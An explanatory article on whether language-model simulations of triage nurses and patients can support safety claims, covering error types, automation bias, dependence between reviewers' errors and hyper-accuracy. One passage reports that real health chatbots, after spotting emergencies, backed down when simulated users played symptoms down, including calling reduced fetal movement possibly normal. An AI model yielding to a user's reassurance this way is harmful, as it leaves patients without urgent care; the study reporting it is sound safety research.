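# Language-model simulations of human error as evidence for safety claims

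## Simulated people, human error and safety claims

In a language-model simulation of people, a large language model (the kind of program that runs a chatbot) plays patients, nurses, customers or officials, and researchers treat its behaviour as evidence about what real people would do. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for using the method in social science, where the aim is to produce data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects. Safety researchers have used the method to study whether a *sociotechnical system* (people, technology, procedures and organisation working together) stays safe when the people in it make mistakes.

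Suppose a hospital plans to install an AI tool for triage, the quick sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai already use such a tool. According to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey of their nurses, it takes vital signs from hospital records, processes the patient's complaint and recommends an urgency level from I to IV. In the studies of primary-care tools that *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews, the tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. The hospital is counting on its nurses to notice such errors and wants to know whether they will.

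Its safety team instructs a language model to act as a triage nurse, gives it a few hundred patients with the tool's advice attached, some of it deliberately wrong, and counts how often the simulated nurse follows the wrong advice. Suppose it does so 8% of the time. The team writes that a nurse's check catches 92% of the tool's errors, and the board approves the purchase. The team has made a *safety claim*, which is a statement that describes a system's risk and that someone will act on. The 8% is an estimate of a *human error probability*, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error, although no human took part.

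Real clinicians can do much worse than 8%. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. That is not the hospital's figure either, because the participants came from a paid online panel, the advice was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate, and after each case they learned whether the advice had been right. Still, results from simulated nurses need to be checked against measurements like this one.

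### Building a simulated nurse

A simulated person usually runs on an ordinary commercial model, and most of the work goes into building the software around it. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated triage nurses to produce recorded conversations for speech research. Those nurses had no AI tool to check, but the hospital would need much the same software.

A simulation starts with the *persona prompt*, the text that tells the model whom to play. In TriageSim, the prompt gives each nurse a gender, a level of experience, a tolerance for risk and a habit of following guidelines strictly or loosely. A model given such a prompt is a *simulated person*. The scenario comes next. In TriageSim, it is a patient with a complaint, vital signs and a pain score, drawn from anonymised emergency records and triage training manuals. The hospital would add the tool's recommendation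 to the scenario.

A second model plays the patient and is given the complaint and the pain but not the vital signs. A third, the "dialogue master", has the full record and supplies a measurement when the nurse requests it. At each turn the nurse can speak, request a measurement or assign an urgency level, and it also logs any warning signs and its confidence. The run ends with a triage decision or at a turn limit. The model has no memory between turns, so the software includes the conversation so far in each prompt.

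In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement but simulated members of the public, who talked for up to ten turns with three health chatbots that real users reach over WhatsApp in India, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers kept a user's lasting traits (such as being a parent short of time) separate from the user's current situation (such as a child with an ear infection who now has a stiff neck), so that they could pair any persona with suitable scenarios.

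A model's word choices are partly random, so the same simulated nurse with the same patient may decide differently on a second run. Researchers therefore run each scenario many times and vary the personas. Because one model produces every run, 500 runs are closer to repeated observations of one person than to observations of 500 nurses. If the model always makes errors on the same cases, the estimate for the whole system can be badly off.

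A program can count the results when the outcome is a choice of urgency level, but when the outcome has to be judged from the conversation, another language model often does the scoring. Mittal and colleagues had an evaluator model judge each transcript against criteria that local experts had set. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tested whether simulated patients could persuade an AI clinician to give in, three models judged each encounter and the majority decided. The researchers acknowledge that the three models may share blind spots.

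Local experts also checked whether Mittal and colleagues' simulated users were believable by comparing their conversations with samples of real ones and asking for changes until they seemed representative. This establishes *face validity*, meaning that a simulation looks plausible to a reader or matches a known story, but it does not establish how often real users behave that way. Simulated users tend to be unrealistically cooperative by default, so the team had to write pushback and the playing down of symptoms into the scenarios. The frequency of these behaviours in the transcripts therefore reflects the researchers' own choice.

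### The attraction for safety research

Srirag and colleagues paid about $1,000 in model fees for 814 conversations, a little over a dollar each. Human alternatives cost far more. An experiment on nurses has to take them off the ward. Medical schools use *standardised patients*, people who play a set case for students to practise on, and *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) cites the staff and logistics they require as a reason educators turned to computer-based patients.

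The speed of simulation also matters because software changes. Mittal and colleagues put each chatbot through two to four rounds of simulation and revised it between rounds. Few hospitals could assemble a new panel of nurses for every revision.

Some scenarios would also be unethical to stage. No ethics committee would let a hospital give a nurse false advice about a real child with meningitis to see whether the nurse objects. Other scenarios are too rare to wait for, or involve a tool that does not exist yet. In these cases, the realistic alternative to a simulation may be an expert's guess.

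### What kind of error?

*Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines a human error as an unintended action or decision that departed from an accepted standard and led to an undesirable outcome. The usual way of classifying such failures comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he starts with intention, asking whether the action went as planned and, if it did, whether the plan was adequate.

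A *slip* is a sound plan badly carried out. The nurse means to override the tool but accidentally clicks the "accept" button next to the one intended. A *lapse* is a failure of memory. The nurse decides to recheck a blood pressure before trusting the tool, but a colleague interrupts and the nurse forgets. In a *mistake*, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In a rule-based mistake, the nurse applies a rule that normally works ("the tool is good on chest pain") to a patient whom it does not fit. In a knowledge-based mistake, the nurse has no rule to go on and reasons wrongly, perhaps from not knowing that the tool ignores the patient's medication. A *violation* is a deliberate breach of procedure, so HSE counts it as a human failure but not as an error. For example, the nurse is required to form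 an independent view before opening the tool's advice but skips that step because the queue is long.

Simulated people relate differently to each of these. Reason attributes slips and lapses to failures of attention. They happen in routine tasks, when worry or a distraction captures the mind, or when something in a familiar sequence has changed. Fatigue makes them more likely. A text-only nurse has no hand that could press the wrong button, doesn't tire by the twelfth hour of a shift, and isn't distracted by a phone ringing in the next room. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that a triage nurse has three to five minutes for each patient, but the model has no such time limit unless someone adds one.

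A model can lose track of a detail in a long transcript, which looks like a lapse from the outside. Users can also prompt it to play an exhausted nurse. The model isn't exhausted, so the errors it then makes come from how people write about exhaustion. These errors might resemble those of real exhausted nurses, but only a comparison with such nurses could establish that.

The gap could be large. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* reports errors that nurses described making or seeing when giving out drugs. Of the 22 that the researchers could classify, 16 were slips or lapses, five were mistakes and one was a violation. In one case, an experienced nurse on a busy ward saw codeine on the chart but gave co-codamol, which the patient had been taking until recently. Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion and estimates that such intrusions make up about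 40% of absent-minded slips. The proportions in the study are rough, because they come from one setting and include only errors that nurses remembered and chose to describe. Checking a tool's advice also takes more judgement than handing out tablets, which probably raises the share of mistakes. Even so, a simulation that produced only mistakes would leave out many of the errors nurses make.

### Automation bias

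*Automation bias* means relying too much on an automated system's output and overlooking contrary information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person follows wrong advice, as when the tool rates a feverish child with a stiff neck as level IV and the nurse enters level IV. In an *error of omission*, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the tool shows no sepsis warning and the nurse does not look for sepsis.

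The hospital's test, as described so far, covers only errors of commission, because it gives the simulated nurse wrong advice but never leaves out a needed warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with software that warned of errors. Correct software cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed warning, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without software. Participants made more errors of omission than of commission overall, but the difference was statistically clear only in simple tasks with interruptions, a condition that is hard to reproduce in text.

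Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

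Automation bias looks like a more promising target for simulation than a slipped hand, since a language model can accept or reject written advice. But *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models reproduced human responses at some stages of thinking about a healthcare decision and departed from them systematically on the consequential choices. The choice that matters to the hospital is the consequential one, which is what the nurse enters, regardless of any earlier doubts. Choudhury and colleagues found a similar split within people. Their participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

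### Level, effect, spread and dependence

A simulated nurse can be "realistic" in several senses. *Level fidelity* means that simulated people err as often as real people in the same condition. *Effect fidelity* means that a change in conditions shifts simulated behaviour in the same direction and by the same amount as human behaviour. *Spread fidelity* means that simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Some invented figures for the hospital, giving the share of wrong advice that nurses accept, show how a simulation can have one kind of fidelity without another.

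| | Quiet shift | Busy shift | Most and least careful nurse, quiet shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nurses | 30% | 45% | 10% and 60% |
| Simulation A | 5% | 20% | 3% and 7% |
| Simulation B | 30% | 30% | 10% and 60% |
| Simulation C | 30% | 45% | 29% and 31% |

Simulation A has only effect fidelity. A busy shift adds 15 points, as it does for real nurses, but the simulated nurses are far more accurate than real ones. Answering correctly where the people being simulated would not is called *hyper-accuracy*. Simulation B matches the level and spread of the quiet shift but misses the effect of a busy one. Matching the level on both shifts would also have matched the effect, but researchers often have human figures for only one condition. Simulation C gets both averages right, but its nurses all behave in effectively the same way. This lack of spread is called *homogeneity*, and it means the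 simulation omits the careless nurse who accepts 60%.

Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 closely predicted the average effects in a set of 70 experiments on Americans. They also describe a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and win a bonus for choosing exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people chose numbers across the range, with a median of 17. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this lack of variation the "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had examined variation.

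Varied personas do not guarantee varied behaviour. When Srirag and colleagues gave their simulated nurses different tolerances for risk, how often the nurses overestimated patients' urgency barely changed. Measured against a clinician who read 50 of the transcripts, the nurses also caught 96% of the warning signs. That accuracy is useful in a collection of sample conversations, but a hospital studying missed warning signs would first want to know how many its own staff miss.

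*Dependence* means that one person's error on a case makes another person's error on the same case more likely. Suppose that every nurse in simulation C accepts the same 30 of 100 wrong recommendations. A second nurse's check then catches nothing that the first nurse missed. If the simulated nurses erred on unrelated cases, the second check would catch most of what the first missed, but the table would look the same. Real nurses fall somewhere in between. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, observed that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved, so real people's errors show some dependence. But people also disagree, since 28 of the 68 clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' series accepted the first wrong recommendation and the rest did not. Reason's well-known picture of safety compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents getting through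 where the holes line up, which happens more readily when errors are more dependent.

### Five kinds of safety claim

How much of this a simulation needs depends on what the hospital wants to say at the end. Safety claims come in five kinds:

1. The system withstands a stated error: if a nurse accepts a wrong "not urgent", a later check still gets the patient to a doctor in time.
2. A path to failure exists: there is at least one sequence of events in which the tool errs, the safeguards do not correct it and the patient comes to harm.
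3. One design is safer than another: nurses catch more wrong advice when the tool displays its reasons than when it does not.
4. The error rate is below a figure: nurses accept fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations.
5. No unacceptable failure will occur: the tool and the nurse will never together send home a patient with a life-threatening condition.

Mittal and colleagues' main result is of the second kind. Their chatbots recognised emergencies in the first few turns, but backed off when the simulated user played the symptoms down without adding any new medical fact. One agreed that reduced movement of a baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal", because the user thought that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot was the real one and a person could plainly make the same remark, so a single transcript is enough to show that this failure can happen. However many such transcripts are collected,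 they can't be used to estimate how many of a clinic's patients will have a conversation that fails in this way.

For a claim of the fourth kind, consider Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, which asks how accurate a tool must be to keep nurses' errors below 10%. This simulation is purely numerical, with no language model playing the nurse, and its core is one line:

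error = R × (1 − A)

Here A is the tool's accuracy and R is reliance, the probability that the nurse follows the tool. For a novice with a complex case, the model's R is about 0.94 when A is 0.894. The predicted error is then 0.94 × 0.106, or just under 10%, so Tajima's threshold for accuracy is about 0.89. The relation between accuracy and reliance comes from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers, none recruited as nurses, guessed with a program's help whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Tajima set the influence of experience and complexity from theory.

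The formula also assumes that a nurse follows wrong advice as readily as right advice, but the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted about 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Tajima analyses a variant in which clinicians overturn wrong advice more often, and describes the thresholds as illustrative until someone tests them on nurses.

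## How identical agents distort estimates of system failure

Tajima's formula gives the average share of cases in which a nurse makes an error by following the tool. But hospitals seldom rely on one nurse for safety. A colleague reviews the decision, or a doctor sees the patient later, so the dependence between people's errors also matters. Two simulations with the correct average can still differ fivefold in how often the whole system fails.

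### Two reviewers and ten kinds of case

Suppose two nurses separately review the tool's wrong recommendations, which come in ten equally common kinds, such as those about feverish children or head injuries in people on blood thinners. Each nurse misses 20% of the errors of every kind, independently of the other. The second nurse therefore catches 80% of the errors the first misses, and both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of all errors.

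Two simulated nurses that run on the same model could instead always miss the errors about feverish children and head injuries and always catch the other eight kinds. Each would still miss 20% of errors, so comparing their average miss rates with those of real nurses would not reveal a problem. But 20% of errors would also get past both of them, because the second would miss every error the first did, and adding more simulated reviewers would not help. This pattern is extreme, although simulated patients have come close to it, with all-or-nothing scores on particular medical scenarios.

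The general result comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on a given input. For the hospital, let p be the proportion of reviewers who would miss a given kind of error. If k reviewers work separately, all of them miss an error of that kind with probability p^k. Averaging over the cases gives

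chance that all k miss = mean of p^k

and for two reviewers this becomes

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

The first term is the failure rate expected under independence, and the variance of p across cases is the excess over that rate. For the real nurses in the example, p is 0.2 in every case, so the variance is zero and the failure rate is 4%. For the simulated nurses, p is 1 for two kinds of case and 0 for the other eight, so the variance is 0.16 and the failure rate is 0.04 + 0.16, or 20%.

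This can happen without anyone conferring or copying. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate it with two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25 because they share a condition, even though neither toss influences the other.

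Assuming that agents fail independently can greatly underestimate system failure even when each agent rarely fails. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the rest each cause at most 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails only about 100 times less often than a single program, whereas it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the programs failed independently.

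### Real people share hard cases

The simulated reviewers' 20% is wrong, but 4% is probably wrong too, because some cases are harder for everybody. Knight and Leveson tested this on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases.

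Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. Some of the shared faults were ordinary human oversights. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases.

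Writing a program is very different from checking a triage level, so the tenfold figure can't be carried over to nurses. But in both tasks, separate people plausibly make mistakes at the same difficult points. A more realistic pair of nurses might each miss 60% of the errors in the two hard kinds of case and 10% in the other eight, which still averages 20%.

| Share of errors missed, by kind of case | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
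|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all ten kinds (independent) | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 60% of two kinds, 10% of eight (shared hard cases) | 20% | 8% | 4.4% |
| 100% of two kinds, 0% of eight (simulated) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The same transcripts can therefore mislead the hospital in either direction. If its safety team runs simulated nurses in pairs, it will conclude that a second check is worthless and may abolish it, even though a second human check would have cut misses from 20% to 8%. If the team instead squares the average simulated miss rate, it will predict a miss rate of 4%, half the actual rate.

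Real checkers also talk to each other, which adds dependence that the formula leaves out. Human Reliability's summary of research on double-checking cites a 2021 study of nurses giving out medicines, by Westbrook and colleagues. The nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent in only about 1% of cases. When the first checker tells the second what to expect, the second is less likely to find an error.

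### The nuclear industry's scale of dependence

Safety analysts in nuclear power estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of successive human errors, so they have long needed to quantify how one error affects the probability of the next. Their standard handbook method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. The analyst picks a level from factors such as how close the two tasks are in time and place. A formula then turns N, the basic probability of the second error, into its probability once the first error has happened. For the reviewers, N is 0.2.

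| Level of dependence | Second error, given the first | With N = 0.2 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The simulated reviewers are in the bottom row of the table, complete dependence. The nurses with shared hard cases fall between moderate and high dependence. A single nurse misses 20% of the errors and both miss 8%, so the second nurse misses 40% of what the first has missed. Under THERP's guidance, complete dependence between two people on the same job is unusual, and zero dependence is even more unusual. THERP also gives the example of a person checking their own sums. Adding a column of figures a second time in the same direction is highly dependent on the first attempt, while adding it in the opposite direction has low dependence.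 Running the same model again on the same prompt resembles adding the column again in the same direction.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

second error, given the first = a + (1 − a) × N

Here, a is the degree of dependence, which the five levels set at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. These values have no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The table is therefore better for placing a simulation roughly on the scale of dependence than for predicting what nurses will do.

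The degree of dependence can instead come from counts. If the first person errs w times and both err m times, then

a = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

If the first nurse misses 100 errors and the second misses 40 of the same ones, then with N at 0.2, a is (40 − 20)/80, or 25%. To calculate a, the hospital needs pairs of people judging the same cases, because separate error rates for each nurse aren't enough.

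Yang and Park tried the formula on pairs of actions by the same operator, using students starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs ran from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, so the individual figures are unreliable. The researchers also had to take N from another method. With a newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts assess how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For a crew whose members react to each other, this works better than a fixed percentage.

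### One careless operator in a hundred

The reviewers differed in which cases they missed. People also differ in how often they err, and a simulation can match the average error rate without reproducing this variation.

In a hypothetical group of 100 control-room operators, 99 err on 0.1% of demands (occasions on which the operator has to act) and one errs on 10%. The average error rate is 0.199%, and the one careless operator makes about half of all the errors. The plant in this example can absorb four errors by the same operator in 100 demands, but not a fifth.

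The careless operator has a 98% chance of making five or more errors in 100 demands. For any of the others, the chance is less than one in ten million. If a manager picks an operator at random for the shift, the chance of five or more errors is about 1%, nearly all of it from the chance of picking the careless one. If the crew is instead simulated as 100 identical operators who each err on 0.199% of demands, the chance falls to about two in a million. The simulation matches the crew's average error rate exactly but understates the risk by a factor of nearly 5,000.

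If a single error is enough to cause the accident, the comparison reverses, and the identical operators are more likely to fail. The probability of at least one error in 100 demands is 18% for them and about 10% for a randomly chosen real operator. The real operators' figure is lower because many of the careless operator's errors occur in a run that has already failed.

Differences between people can also hide the effect of a new tool. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. The support made no significant difference on average, but it helped the readers who were less skilled at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered the better ones. A simulation built around one typical reader could reproduce that average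 and still be wrong about the tool's effect in a clinic staffed by experts.

### Why more runs do not add more people

A safety team that is unsure of its estimate may run the simulation more times. Suppose the simulated nurse accepted 8% of the tool's wrong recommendations in 500 runs. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, is roughly 5.6% to 10.4%. With 50,000 runs, it shrinks to between 7.8% and 8.2%, which makes the evidence look stronger even though no real nurses have been observed.

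The interval gives the range in which the acceptance rate would probably settle if the same model ran indefinitely with the same prompts and cases. But the team wants to know about nurses, and its uncertainty about them comes from both the randomness in each nurse's decisions and the differences between nurses. More observations of each nurse reduce the first source of uncertainty, but only observing more nurses reduces the second. Extra runs of one model reduce only the first, and they don't correct any systematic gap between the model and the nurses.

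Eckhardt and Lee similarly distinguish a particular program from the population of programmers who might have written it. A particular program either fails on an input or doesn't. Running it again shows where it fails, but not what share of programmers would have made the same fault, which is the p in the formula for joint failure. They add that a few versions are also weak evidence, because two particular programs might never fail on the same input even if programmers in general err independently, much as two heads in two tosses don't prove a coin biased. A hospital that runs its test on three commercial models has perhaps three draws, and they don't come from a population of nurses.

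The usual answer to the objection that simulated agents are too alike is to give each one a persona. Prompts describing 500 different nurses vary the input, but Wu and colleagues argue that the agents' behavior is what needs to vary. Most of the studies they reviewed that measured this found less variation than among people. They also ask what a simulation with many near-identical agents adds, since simple mathematics can often predict how such a group will behave.

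*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth* (2025) quantifies the problem by limiting how many simulated answers may go into a confidence interval. The method sets the limit using survey questions that both people and the model have answered, so that the interval still covers the human value as often as it should. The limit works as an effective sample size, the number of people the model is worth. It depends on how far the model's answers are from human ones, and more computing power doesn't raise it.

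If real nurses at the hospital accept 30% of the wrong recommendations, the simulated rate of 8% is off by 22 percentage points. A poll of n nurses, each judging one case, has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7/n), which equals 22 points when n is about four. The 50,000 runs would then be about as accurate as asking four nurses. The team can't know this without some human answers to compare against.

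### Which way the estimate goes wrong

Whether shared errors make a system look too dangerous or too safe depends on how the system fails. A double check fails only if both nurses err, so the simulation overstates the risk. The simulated pair fails in 20% of cases, compared with 8% for nurses with shared hard cases. If instead one nurse sets a patient's urgency on arrival, another sets it again an hour later, and a wrong level at either point does harm, the simulation understates the risk. Nurses with shared hard cases make at least one error in 32% of cases, while the simulated pair does so in only 20%, because both simulated nurses err on the same patients.

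Under majority voting, adding nurses from the group with shared hard cases reduces missed errors only up to a point. One nurse misses 20% of errors, a majority of three misses 15.2%, and a majority of five misses 14.3%. The rate then rises to 14.4% with seven and approaches 20% as the panel grows, because most nurses get the two hard kinds of case wrong and so a large panel reliably gets them wrong too. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their software examples, where seven versions did best. If the errors were independent, every extra pair of voters would help. A panel of the simulated nurses misses 20% at any size, so a hospital could not use it to choose the size of a real panel.

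All this assumes checkers of the same kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions produced by different methods, and for two unlike checkers the variance gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other:

chance that both miss = (mean miss rate of the first) × (mean miss rate of the second) + covariance

The covariance between two people's failures can be negative. Suppose a nurse misses 20% of errors, always of the same two kinds, and a pharmacist also misses 20%, always of two other kinds. Together they miss none. Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different components can in theory do better than independent ones. A simulation that uses one model for both the nurse and the pharmacist may well fail to reproduce this advantage, and would then underestimate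 how much safer the hospital is when its staff miss different errors.

A triage tool and the nurse who checks it judge patients differently. A real nurse, for example, can see that a child is limp and grey. If the tool is a language model, a simulated nurse built on a similar model may find the same patients difficult and agree with the tool in the cases it gets wrong.

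## Surveys and laboratory tasks compared with human answers

Surveys and laboratory tasks allow a direct comparison between simulated and real people, because both can answer the same questions. The human participants are mostly online volunteers who give one-off answers with little at stake, so a simulation that matches their answers may still fail to predict the errors of nurses on a busy ward. A hospital has little reason to trust a simulation for that purpose if it does badly on questionnaires.

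### Simulated people who know too much

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) introduced the term hyper-accuracy in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They reran four classic experiments with OpenAI's models in place of the participants. Their prompts read like an experimenter's notes that stopped mid-sentence ("Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was"), and the model completed the sentence. They changed the title and surname to simulate up to 1,000 different participants.

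In three of the experiments, the best model behaved much as people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People usually reject very unfair offers, even though accepting would earn them more money. The best model also rarely accepted $1 or less, and it nearly always accepted $5 or more. The smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter orders participants to give someone what they believe are increasingly strong electric shocks. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 continued to the end, as did 75 of the 100 simulated participants.

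In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked simulated participants for numbers that most people can only guess at, such as how many bones an adult has. With the three newest models, most simulated participants gave the exact figure, even for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is. In the story, the child works out that driving there at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

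Later models have the same problem. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had six models play real people whose earlier survey answers were in the prompt. They tested the models on 16 effects from research on biased judgement and compared the results with the effects found in those same people. Five models reproduced five to seven of the effects, and the best, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11.

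Two of the failures show how the models differ from people. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. It depends on not knowing the answer, but when asked how many countries Africa has, three of the models correctly answered 54 in 93% to almost 100% of cases. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing, and it leads some people to refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease. In the scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse, but refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% in the five models for which they give figures.

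In the hospital case, hyper-accuracy would mostly affect mistakes that come from missing knowledge. A nurse who has never encountered the condition behind the symptoms may follow a wrong "not urgent" label, but the model simulating that nurse has probably been trained on a lot of text about the condition. The simulated nurse would then catch errors that real nurses miss, which would make the tool look safer than it is.

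### Do stronger models err less like people?

If models imitate people poorly because they know too much, better models should imitate people less well. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The prompts were minimal, so the study tests the models' own choices more than their ability to imitate other people.

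The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems step by step, chose almost exactly as if they were calculating average winnings. The correlation between their choices and choices based only on average winnings was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. For people it was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to follow average winnings.

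Reasoning models were therefore the less human of the two groups, but the conversational models were not very human either. Claude Haiku 4.5, the closest of the leading models, reached a correlation of 0.42 with people. Conversational models also made errors that people mostly did not. Their choices shifted heavily with the order of the two gambles and with whether the wording described gains or losses. People's choices were much steadier in both respects, closer to those of the reasoning models.

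A simulation can thus make about as many errors as people do, but for different reasons. Suppose a simulated nurse accepts 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations, the same share as real nurses, but mainly because "accept" is the first option in the prompt. If the hospital then tests a screen that lists "override" first, the simulated error rate will drop, but the real one may not.

In this study, among models whose weights anyone can download, larger ones tended to be somewhat closer to both people and the calculator than smaller ones of the same kind. Mathematical training, by contrast, moved models away from human choices, so the answer depends on whether "stronger" means larger or trained in mathematical reasoning. The newest models compared in this section are from the generation of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and later ones may differ.

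### Digital twins of real individuals

One response is to use a *digital twin*, a language model whose prompt contains a large amount of data about the real person it should imitate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of digital twins so far. It drew on a panel of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, which were preregistered (the plan was published before the data were collected), and 1,784 took part. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the new studies' questions too, and the researchers compared each person with their own twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

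The two main measures were accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the range of the answer scale. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who score high on a question have twins that also score high.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
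|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The simulations were 75% accurate, only 12 percentage points better than random answers. Adding two and a half hours of personal data made them almost no more accurate than using a few demographic facts. The personal data did help to rank people, but the correlation was a weak 0.2, about the same as between height and intelligence.

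The twins' average answers were also off, by about a third of the standard deviation (a measure of how far people's answers spread around their average). The researchers calculated that this makes the twins' average about as accurate as the average of ten real people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

Part of the difficulty is that individual people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the same personal data, together with real answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people's answers, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation that the program reached with about 180 people's answers. A simulation is therefore unlikely to identify which nurse will miss which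 error, but hospitals seldom need it to.

The five distortions that give the paper its title are of more concern, because they also affect conclusions about groups:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins differed from one another less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
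- *Stereotyping.* They were closer still to the answers of a model that knew only the demographic facts.
- *Representation bias.* Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- *Ideological bias.* The twins trusted other people more than their counterparts did, and they were also friendlier to technology. For instance, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
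- *Hyper-rationality.* On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge.

A simulated nurse who likes algorithms more than real nurses do might accept more of the advice from the hospital's tool. Hyper-rationality would have the opposite effect. The two biases could cancel out and produce a believable acceptance rate, but that rate would become inaccurate as soon as the hospital changed the tool.

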